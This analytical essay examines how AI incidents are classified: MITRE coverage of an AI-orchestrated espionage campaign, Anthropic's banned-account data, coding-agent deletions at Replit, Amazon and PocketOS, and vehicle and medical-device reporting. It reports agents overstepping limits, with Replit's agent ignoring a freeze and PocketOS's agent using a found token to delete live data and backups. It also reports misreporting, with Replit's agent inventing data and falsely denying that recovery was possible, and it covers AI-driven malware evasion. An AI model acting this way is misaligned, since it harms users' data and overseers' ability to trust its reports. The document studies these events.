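### Why victims' records would probably not mention AI

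MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue lists techniques for attacking computer systems, while a separate catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI. The ATT&CK entry for this campaign has 26 lines, and 24 of them describe ordinary activities such as scanning a network, copying a database or logging in with a stolen password. Only the other two are mainly about what AI contributed. One covers obtaining an AI tool, and the other covers using it to generate content, in this case written records of the attack.

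A victim would have trouble seeing either. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Generate Content* (2026) warns that much of this activity happens outside the target organisation's view. The victim's logs show a scan, a login and a large download, but not whether a person or a model decided on the next step.

Verizon's latest study covers breaches up to October 2025, so it could include some of these victims. In those cases, the investigator probably recorded an exploited vulnerability or stolen credentials without mentioning Claude. A victim in IBM's survey could report that the attacker used AI, but would be unlikely to know unless Anthropic had told it. Anthropic did notify affected organisations "as appropriate", but an organisation can't expect a similar notice if the attackers run the model on their own computers.

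Forrester argues that AI vendors are the only parties with sufficient visibility into how attackers use AI. That is mostly right, but investigators sometimes find evidence by chance. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed two intrusion campaigns in Latin America and found that the attackers in one had installed an AI chat interface on their attack servers. AI vendors' visibility is also limited. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, so it would miss any part of an attack that used another company's model.

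### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic also publishes figures on banned accounts, which are different from breaches or incidents. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The 793 users in Verizon's report come from an 11-month version of the same data.

Anthropic summarized what each account's user had done and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observations. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about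 20, so a wide range of techniques is no longer a good sign of expertise.

The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. The score is the sum of three parts: up to 35 points for the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues added the parts rather than multiplying them so that an account with no known victim could still score highly. An account with 30 points on each of the first two parts and none for impact would score 60, above the average of 46.8. This method is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

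Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. We can work out how much better it would have had to be to explain all of it:

- First half: 33.5 ÷ 66.5 = 0.50 riskier accounts for each low-risk one
- Second half: 56.1 ÷ 43.9 = 1.28 riskier accounts for each low-risk one

If the attackers had not changed, riskier accounts would have had to become about 2.5 times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change for six months. But Anthropic expanded its detection after the espionage campaign, in the middle of the study period, and the risk score uses the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers.

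The techniques changed much less than the risk scores. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, and its use for phishing fell 8.6%. This fits the claim that attackers were using AI at later stages of an attack. The scores may have jumped because many accounts were just below the medium threshold and a small change pushed them over it.

Like the version given to Verizon, the set of 832 includes only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, and it doesn't show which of them breached anyone. Guru and colleagues also kept only the cases with enough detail to classify. The number of bans can rise because more people misuse Claude or because Anthropic gets better at catching them.

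Even the number of attackers is uncertain, because the study treats each account as one actor and the espionage group used several accounts. When criminals steal a customer's API key, their activity appears under the customer's name, so two actors can look like one. Anthropic later described a political hacker who ran a month-long campaign using only stolen keys.

### Does an AI-run attack need its own category?

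All 13,873 observations fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but Guru and colleagues argue that the catalogue has a gap because it had no entry for an AI system that directs an attack by itself. Their main evidence is the espionage campaign, which received the maximum risk score of 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The campaign stood out because Claude linked the techniques together and chose many of the next steps.

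The score of 100 is Anthropic's own judgement, so the comparison shows only that counting techniques differs from scoring risk. But somebody who read only the list of techniques could not tell this campaign from one in which people did all the work.

The opposing view is that AI makes familiar attacks faster and needs no category of its own. Hermes Codex, a security site, paraphrases MITRE as saying that AI changes an attack's scale and tools but not the attacker's goals. In a talk listed on MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CKcon 6.0* page, Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argued more broadly that attackers have mostly used the same few techniques for years. ATT&CK also describes what attackers do rather than who gives the orders, so it has no technique number for a human directing a team of hackers either.

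Later cases give each side some support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026 and finds that the approach used in the 2025 campaign has spread to every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

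Many of the methods were familiar. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work, but the Drift thief had earlier stolen customers' tokens from a supplier with no known help from AI. Unit 42 also found attackers in Latin America combining AI with well-known techniques.

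Speed can still change what defenders have to do. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuild it until the products no longer could. Rebuilding malware to avoid detection is an old technique, but defenders gain much less time from learning to recognise a piece of malware if the attacker can replace it automatically.

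These cases don't show how common AI-run attacks have become, because Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

MITRE has updated its catalogue since version 18, which Guru and colleagues used. Version 19, released in April 2026, added the espionage campaign and, according to the security company SCYTHE, techniques for generating content and querying public AI services. Neither technique describes an AI directing an attack. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) reports that version 20, released on 13 October, added further AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The gap that Anthropic described in June may therefore be smaller now.

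The two views can be reconciled, because the categories that Guru and colleagues propose cut across the existing techniques, and MITRE could add them without renaming any. Each attack record would still list the ordinary techniques, with a new field for whether AI only gave advice, carried out steps or chose them. Investigators could then measure whether AI-run attacks were faster or reached more victims than others that used the same techniques.

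## Coding agents that damaged live systems

AI can also damage a computer system with no attacker involved. Coding agents run commands as well as write code, so they can delete data. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a website where people build software by describing it, deleted a customer's live database. Replit's chief executive accepted that his product was at fault. In December 2025 a service in Amazon's cloud stopped working for 13 hours after engineers let an agent called Kiro make changes. Amazon insists that the outage was due to user error and had nothing to do with AI.

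### The Replit deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He was building an app for it without a developer and posted about his progress, so most of what is known comes from him. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) and a later account by SaaStr give this sequence:

1. On 17 July, his seventh day of building software this way, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.
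2. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and reports. He then found that it had deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, although he had declared a freeze on changes.
3. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not restore it.
4. By 19 July he had tried Replit's rollback function anyway, and it worked.
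5. On 20 July he tried to freeze the code again, and the agent changed it within seconds.

Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the agent, and nothing in Replit enforced it.

Afterwards Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze. It said it had, wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and rated the damage at 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. These answers are weak evidence of the cause, though news reports treated them as a confession. Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, and a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the command. The agent was also wrong about the rollback. A log of its commands would be much better evidence.

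SaaStr blames the agent's false statement about recovery on its lack of access to Replit's documentation. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, so Lemkin could have looked it up. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Lemkin as saying that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim, but "the same things would have happened".

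Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of test and live databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Replit's 2026 documentation describes a separate live database, which opens as read-only in the company's database tool.

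### The Kiro dispute

The Financial Times published the first public account of the Amazon event, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, in February 2026. Four people familiar with the event told the paper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers also did not get a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

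Amazon replied the next day that the cause was a misconfigured role, which had overly broad permissions. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

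The two accounts differ less than their headlines do. In its published replies, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper reported the permissions problem. Amazon and the newspaper disagree about which of these to call the cause.

Three employees said that Q Developer, an older Amazon tool, had been involved in a second, earlier outage. Amazon first described both events as user error and said that the earlier one had not affected a customer-facing cloud service. In its later reply, it called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier event affected only an internal system.

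Amazon called AI's involvement a coincidence and said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least weekly, and at that level of use AI would be involved in many outages even if it caused none of them. Amazon could test its claim by publishing outages per 1,000 changes made with and without AI.

### Four candidate causes

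| Candidate cause | Replit | Kiro |
|---|---|---|
| The model's action | It ran destructive commands despite the freeze | It chose to delete and recreate the environment |
| The permissions | The agent could change the live database | The engineer's role was too broad, and Kiro shared it |
| The operator's decision | Lemkin relied on an instruction as a safeguard and did not know that the test and live databases were the same | Engineers let Kiro work without a second approval |
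| The product's design | One database served for testing and live use, and users had no way to enforce a freeze | Kiro's default request for authorisation did not prevent the deletion |

Changing any one of the first three would probably have prevented the harm in both cases. For example, the same command would have wiped a test copy if Replit had kept the databases apart, and sharing a database would have caused no damage that day if the agent had followed its instructions.

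The last entry for Kiro is the least certain because Amazon's explanation is incomplete. Broad permissions explain how Kiro was able to carry out the deletion, but not why it went ahead when it asks for authorisation by default. The engineer may have approved the request without reading it carefully, or turned off such requests, or Kiro may have failed to ask. The first two would point more to operator error and the third to a fault in the product. One senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes a careful approval unlikely.

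### An engineer with the same permissions

Amazon argues that the same issue "could occur with any developer tool" or with a manual action. This resembles the substitution test with a human engineer in Kiro's place, but it covers only what could have happened. An engineer with the same role could certainly have deleted the environment. Whether one would have depends on what the task was and what Kiro knew about the system, and Amazon has published neither. Engineers normally rebuild an environment from scratch if nobody is using it, but it would be strange to do that while customers were relying on it.

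People also make this kind of mistake. In 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, accidentally deleted data from a live database while trying to fix a technical problem. A human developer on Lemkin's project could have done the same, especially since the project used one database for both testing and live use.

The comparison fits the deletion better than the events around it. Lemkin says he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr links them to the freeze and The Register to the invented records, but few developers would ignore that many warnings about either. The agent's false claim that a rollback would not work is an even clearer difference. A human colleague might have made the same mistake, but an ordinary database tool would not have produced any such claim. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data could have been lost permanently.

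It therefore makes sense to apply the test to each step separately. Poorly separated databases made the Replit deletion likely, so it was partly an ordinary accident. Ignoring the freeze and misreporting the recovery options were model failures, and a person with the same permissions probably wouldn't have done both.

An agent's speed matters more in the steps before it deletes a database than in the deletion itself, which a person can do just as quickly with one command. The agent can go from a minor error to a destructive "fix" before anybody has read what it is doing.

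### Recording several causes

User error and AI error can both contribute to the same event. Aviation investigators have long accepted that an accident can have several causes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. An automatic warning system had instructed one crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend, and they followed the controller. The German investigators' list of causes included the crew's descent, the controller's late reaction, the poor integration of the warning system into aviation's rules, and a management that tolerated one controller working alone at night. Hospitals often investigate similarly, recording confusing packaging or short staffing alongside a nurse's dosing mistake.

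How a database handles several causes can reverse its statistics. Suppose that coding agents are involved in 100 outages. In 60 of them the harm required both a bad action by the model and permissions that were too broad. In 25 only the permissions were at fault, and in 15 only the model was:

- One label each, with the model taking precedence: 75% AI error, 25% user error
- One label each, with permissions taking precedence: 15% AI error, 85% user error
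- All contributing causes: model 75%, permissions 85%, both 60%

Only the third line shows how often fixing either would have helped. But a long list of causes can leave nobody responsible, and it doesn't show what to fix first. A database could reduce this problem by recording, for each cause, how good the evidence is and whether removing that cause alone would have prevented the harm. Aviation investigators are also independent and have access to flight recorders, while in the Kiro case Amazon holds the evidence and has an interest in the result.

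Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. A briefing note for an engineering meeting listed "novel GenAI usage" without established safeguards among the "contributing factors", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Fortune (2026) reported that a reference to AI-assisted changes disappeared from the document before the meeting. Amazon may have removed it to correct a mistake or to avoid embarrassment.

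Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have", as quoted in Fortune. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that Amazon blamed an engineer who acted on inaccurate advice, not faulty AI-written code. If the advice came from an AI tool, then the tool, the engineer and the systems that let the mistake spread all contributed.

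### Who gains from each label

| Party | How "AI error" can help | How "user error" can help |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | It can promise a fix in the next version | Its product looks sound, and it may owe less |
| Customer | It has a stronger claim against the vendor | It can keep using the tool and change its own settings |
| Insurer | It may not have to pay if the policy excludes losses from AI, or may recover money from the vendor | It may not have to pay if the policy requires proper access controls |
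| Regulator | An AI authority has a reason to act | Existing rules on IT and security may be enough |

Amazon was both vendor and customer, so by citing "user error" it blamed its own staff and settings. That may still have been less damaging than blaming Kiro, which it wants to sell to others. Replit could less easily blame Lemkin, because it markets its product to people who can't program, and they can't be expected to check how their databases are set up.

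Customers also have an interest in how an incident is described. SaaStr puts most of the blame on Replit and concedes only briefly that it had not realised the databases were shared. Neither side's label is reliable enough for an incident database to adopt without checking what happened.

### How the databases recorded the two events

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor count both events. The database's *Incident 1152* covers Replit. Its title refers to "Loss of Production Data", but its description says that the agent's false statement delayed recovery, which implies that the data was recovered. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly refers to "permanent data loss". Its AI-generated explanation also attributes the harm to "malfunction and misuse", but Lemkin wasn't using the agent to harm anyone.

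For Kiro, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives both accounts and files Amazon's reply as a response, which is a fair summary of a dispute that editors can't settle. But the entry's automatic classification lists AI as the main cause and lack of capability or robustness as the problem. The Replit entry has the same labels. A researcher who downloaded only the classifications would not learn that the Kiro case is disputed.

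The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) follows the newspaper's account but introduces two errors. It attributes both outages to Kiro, though employees had linked the earlier one to Q Developer. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", though engineers had allowed them, according to the original report.

The monitor counts the interruption as harm to critical infrastructure, which is a broad reading for a tool that displays cloud spending. The limited harm may be a better reason than the cause to leave this event out. AIID's current guide for editors excludes even large chatbot outages unless they lead to something worse, and no customer contacted Amazon about this one. The Financial Times described a 15-hour Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 as far more severe and did not link it to AI tools. A list of AI incidents would therefore omit the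 more severe outage while including the minor one, so it is a poor guide to the biggest threats to cloud services.

### The PocketOS deletion

A deletion in April 2026 left a fuller public record, because the customer and its cloud provider both published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. It was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

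1. The agent was working in a test environment when it found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens gave access to everything.
4. A single request deleted the live database and the backups stored on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system asked for no confirmation.

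The next morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the lost data, as Tom's Hardware reported.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says that the agent broke written rules against destructive actions, and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known how much the token could do. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, blames PocketOS for not strictly supervising a tool with well-known dangers. It argues that teams switch off the approvals that would protect them. Crane doesn't say which approvals his team required, so this part of the dispute is hard to settle.

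Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) mentions an "overeager agent" and the token it found on a developer's machine, but Railway responded by fixing its own product. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through its API, which programs use, took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours for both. In Railway's longer account, Abdelwahab explains that the company had built its safeguards into the interfaces people click through, while agents tend to use the API.

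A human engineer with the same token could have sent the same request, but would probably have used the website instead and been able to undo the mistake. Because a design that was reasonably safe for people was dangerous for agents, both the agent and the design belong in the record.

The databases again differ in emphasis. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and doesn't mention the token. The AI Incident Database names the makers of Cursor and Claude as developers and PocketOS as the deployer. It also lists Railway's API, which is ordinary software, among the implicated AI systems. The API should instead be recorded as a contributing cause.

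## Crash reports for automated vehicles

A reporting scheme can avoid disputes like the one over Kiro by requiring only that an automated system was in use, not that it caused the harm. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has done this for cars since 2021. Its Standing General Order requires carmakers and robotaxi companies to report certain crashes if a driving system was on shortly before the crash, whoever was at fault.

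### The 30-second trigger

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash is reportable only if the driving system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the 30 seconds allow for handovers between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about which of them is in control. A crash meets this test if a driver switches the system off and hits a tree 20 seconds later, or if somebody runs into the back of a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

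A crash is any physical impact with another road user or with property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. Cause matters only when the car touches nothing. The car then counts as involved if it contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's crash, for example by braking suddenly. Companies must report what they learn from any source, including news stories and lawsuits, without verifying it first. NHTSA wants the reports while the evidence is fresh.

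The order therefore deliberately counts many crashes in which AI was merely present. The car at the red light would have hit an ordinary taxi too, so that crash fails the substitution test. This is acceptable because NHTSA uses the reports to find crashes that deserve an investigation. Because the trigger is broad and objective, companies also don't have to judge their own products before they report.

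Crash-based reporting misses harm that occurs without a collision. Law360's "NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders" reports that the US transport department has urged developers to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of police, fire engines and ambulances. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything, its operator has no crash to report, even if the patient dies.

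### Two classes of system

The order covers two classes of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to pay full attention. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so they need no human driver within their operating area.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 assistance | Automated driving system |
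|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
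| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash. A company that reports late or incompletely can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems. The first total is higher because it includes 2,615 monthly reports of minor damage, which makers of Level 2 systems never have to file. Counting only five-day reports, the totals are 2,810 for automated driving and 3,704 for Level 2, though even these include tow-aways for one class but not the other. Neither comparison shows which kind of system is riskier, because Level 2 systems are in millions of cars and self-driving fleets are far smaller.

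### A new threshold in June 2025

Until June 2025, companies had to report any crash of a self-driving car that caused any property damage. The third amendment, which took effect on 16 June, introduced the $1,000 threshold and its exceptions. It also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash by different companies. The law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order, which would have cut the count to zero.

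To see the effect of the threshold, suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has 100 crashes a month, both before and after the change. Twenty are serious enough for a five-day report, 30 cause only property damage but more than $1,000 of it, and 50 cause less damage. In 30 of those 50, another vehicle hits the self-driving car.

- Old rule: 20 + 30 + 50 = 100 reports
- New rule: 20 + 30 + 20 = 70 reports

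Reports fall by 30% although the cars drive as before. A chart that spans June 2025 without marking the change would wrongly suggest that safety had improved.

The new rule also makes the remaining reports harder to compare with human crashes. Waymo (2025) notes that a minor crash now counts if its car hits another road user but often doesn't if another road user hits its car, and that no data on human drivers have this asymmetry. Waymo therefore stopped publishing a comparison for crashes with any damage or injury. The asymmetry makes sense for finding defects, since a stationary car that another driver hits is less likely to be defective.

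NHTSA reviewed the order again in May 2026 and kept it unchanged, though it plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. It rejected requests to add near misses because reporting them would create extra work for companies. It also kept the 30-second window, partly because changing it would make new reports difficult to compare with old ones. Its change to the damage threshold a year earlier raises the same problem. Without a regulation or an extension, the reporting duty ends in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued the current version.

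### Cars that report their own crashes

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, warns that the counts are not adjusted for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive, and that a maker whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

Self-driving cars have many sensors and usually belong to a fleet, so their operators hear about most crashes quickly. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some record very little. Manufacturers can miss even fatal crashes. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Its cars did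 send it data, but Ford had not designed that system to transmit crash data.

Suppose that two carmakers each have customers who drive 2 billion miles a year with Level 2 assistance on, and that each has 100 reportable crashes. Maker A's cars send an alert after nearly every crash, while Maker B relies mainly on its customers:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the maker learns of and reports | 95 | 20 |
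| Actual rate per 100 million miles | 5 | 5 |
| Reported rate per 100 million miles | 4.75 | 1 |

Maker A looks almost five times as dangerous as Maker B. Knowing the mileage doesn't correct this, because the makers differ only in the share detected, one of the terms in the count formula. Maker B also has a reason not to install better equipment, since that would make its record look worse.

Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can monitor its cars to look for crashes. That would remove part of this incentive, though a manufacturer could still avoid the requirement by building cars that can't send data. Researchers can already partly allow for the problem, because each report includes how the company learned of the crash. In its first data release, NHTSA found that companies most often learned of crashes from data the cars sent automatically, with customer complaints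 second for Level 2 systems. A manufacturer whose reports come almost entirely from complaints has probably missed many crashes.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, so anyone can turn its crash reports into a rate. By Waymo's count, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas:

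- Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 = about 182 injury crashes
- Human drivers over the same distance: 3.77 × 271.3 = about 1,023
- Difference: about 841 fewer, or 82%

The figure of 182 is good news when compared with the figures for human drivers, though it would seem alarming on its own and will keep growing as long as the company operates.

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo's researchers start with police records and traffic data for ordinary passenger vehicles in the counties where the company operates, excluding freeways. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They then raise the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. From Waymo's own count, they remove crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, since police records would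 not count the car in either case.

Correcting for unreported crashes affects the result less than one might expect. If Waymo made the correction by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

Crash rates also depend on whether the unit is crashes or crashed vehicles. A crash between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's figure is a count of crashed vehicles, since each of its cars in a crash adds one to the total. Comparing it with 1.9 rather than 3.3 would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

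The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the analysis doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. The traffic data don't allow an adjustment for time of day, and the cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have criticised the data because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The largest reduction, 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, is less certain than the 82% reduction because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes.

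Waymo has a stake in these results. Its staff developed the methods and published them in a peer-reviewed journal, but their latest paper there covers only 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of the current total. The company also publishes the data files, so outsiders can repeat its calculations.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and about a quarter of the crashes, such as those in which the system was off or no real crash took place. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police.

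Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed this test, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Comparing all 736 with police records would therefore have overstated the self-driving companies' crashes more than fourfold. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, the latter very close to Waymo's own figure.

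The results for individual cities differ more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both can be right because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but a claim that the cars are "safer in San Francisco" could refer to either figure.

Both analyses use Waymo's own crash reports and mileage, so IIHS checked the company's method more than its data. Waymo risks fines if it hides crashes, but the order does not require it to report mileage or to ensure that any mileage it reports is accurate. IIHS attributed 50 of the police-reportable crashes to Cruise and 10 to Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but could not calculate a rate for either because neither supplied its mileage.

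IIHS has asked NHTSA to make mileage reports compulsory. NHTSA declined in May 2026, saying that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that the agency can request mileage during an investigation. This describes the order's purpose fairly but is a weak reason to refuse. NHTSA already expects companies to spend about two hours on each of several thousand crash reports a year, and a monthly mileage figure for each self-driving fleet would add little work. It would let the public calculate crash rates for every company instead of only the one that volunteers its mileage.

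### From a crash report to a recall

A crash report records that a system was on. A defect finding means something in a vehicle's design, construction or performance poses an unreasonable risk to safety. In a recall, the manufacturer tells owners and the regulator about such a defect and fixes it. NHTSA uses crash reports to decide what to investigate, but most reports never lead to a recall.

A recall can also happen without a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about 20 such cases, and NHTSA had opened an investigation after a news report about another in Atlanta. Waymo knew of no injuries. It fixed the fault with a software update, so the cars did not have to go back to a garage.

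The crash-reporting order did not apply to these events because the cars hit nothing. A count of crash reports would include the robotaxi that another driver hit at a red light, although nothing was wrong with its software, and omit a fault that could have killed a child. Recalls are no better as a measure of harm. This recall could be counted as one defect, about 20 known violations or more than 3,000 vehicles, and none of these figures measures how many people were hurt.

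### Which defects belong in an AI incident database

The kind of part that failed is a reasonable first guide to whether a product defect is also a model failure. If a robotaxi's seat belt doesn't lock, the fault is an ordinary product defect, since the same belt would fail in any car. The school bus fault was in how the software drove, so it was both a model failure and a product defect under existing vehicle law.

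There is a good case for leaving even software faults to the vehicle regulator. NHTSA can demand internal data and push a company to fix the problem, which the editors of the AI Incident Database can't do. NHTSA also already publishes recalls, so copying them into a second collection would create duplicates. It could also make a company that recalls its software promptly look worse than one that hides its faults.

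Vehicle regulators organise their records around vehicles. An engineer who builds delivery robots or automated forklifts could learn from a car that mishandled a stopped bus, but is unlikely to search car recalls. An AI database that left out every field with its own regulator would also give a distorted picture to anyone using it to set research priorities, since cars and medical devices are among the areas where AI can most directly injure people.

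The second argument seems stronger, as long as the database records the recall as a defect and not as another incident. The AI Incident Database could file the school bus fault as an issue, its category for weaknesses without a specific harmful event. It could then link the issue to any case that meets its test for an incident or near miss. Including the official recall number would let researchers remove the duplicate when they combine the two sources.

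### Medical devices

US medical-device reports have almost the opposite problem to crash reports. Manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices, but the reports often don't show whether AI had anything to do with what happened.

*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that contain AI. It classed 108 (25%) as potentially related to the AI, and another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. The share that involved the AI could therefore be as high as 60%, or below 25% if some of the potential cases had another cause. Counting all 429 as AI incidents would include many ordinary faults, such as a broken part in a scanner whose software worked correctly.

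NHTSA's approach would help with medical devices but would need some changes. A driving system is either on or off, and the car can often record which, but a medical device may use AI for only one step among many, and a doctor may see the AI's output hours before the patient is harmed. A report could instead state whether the device's AI produced an output for the patient, what the output was, and whether anyone relied on it. Hospitals could report the first of these without deciding whether the AI was to blame.

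## The same events counted under different rules

NHTSA counts a crash if a driving system was on, even if the system did nothing wrong. Other schemes use very different tests. The table below applies six schemes to four real cases and three typical ones. The typical cases are a crash that hospitalizes the driver of a car with driver assistance on, an employee who pastes source code into an unapproved chatbot with no known leak, and a scammer who uses a deepfake to persuade an employee to pay. Wei and Heim cite a real scam of this last kind that cost $25.6 million.

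The answers assume that every law was in force and that whoever did the counting knew the facts.

| Event | IBM's three measures | VERIS | AIID | OECD | EU serious incident | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift theft | Unclear: an attack on AI only if the victim regards Drift as an AI application | Counted: data reached an outsider | Not counted: AI did not cause the harm | Counted: use of AI "indirectly" led to harm | Not counted: no AI malfunction | Not counted: no frontier model involved |
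| EchoLeak | Not counted: no known attack | Not counted: no known compromise | Not counted: an issue, with no known harm | Not counted: a hazard, with only plausible harm | Not counted: no known harm | Not counted: none of the four listed events |
| Espionage campaign | Counted: attackers used AI | Counted: data reached an outsider | Counted: malicious use of AI | Counted: "use" includes misuse | Unclear: deceiving a model's safeguards may not be a malfunction | Not counted: no known injuries or $1 billion loss |
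| Replit deletion | Not counted: no attack and no shadow AI | Counted: data became unavailable | Counted: the agent helped cause the loss | Counted: "malfunction" | Not counted: not a high-risk system | Not counted: nobody hurt |
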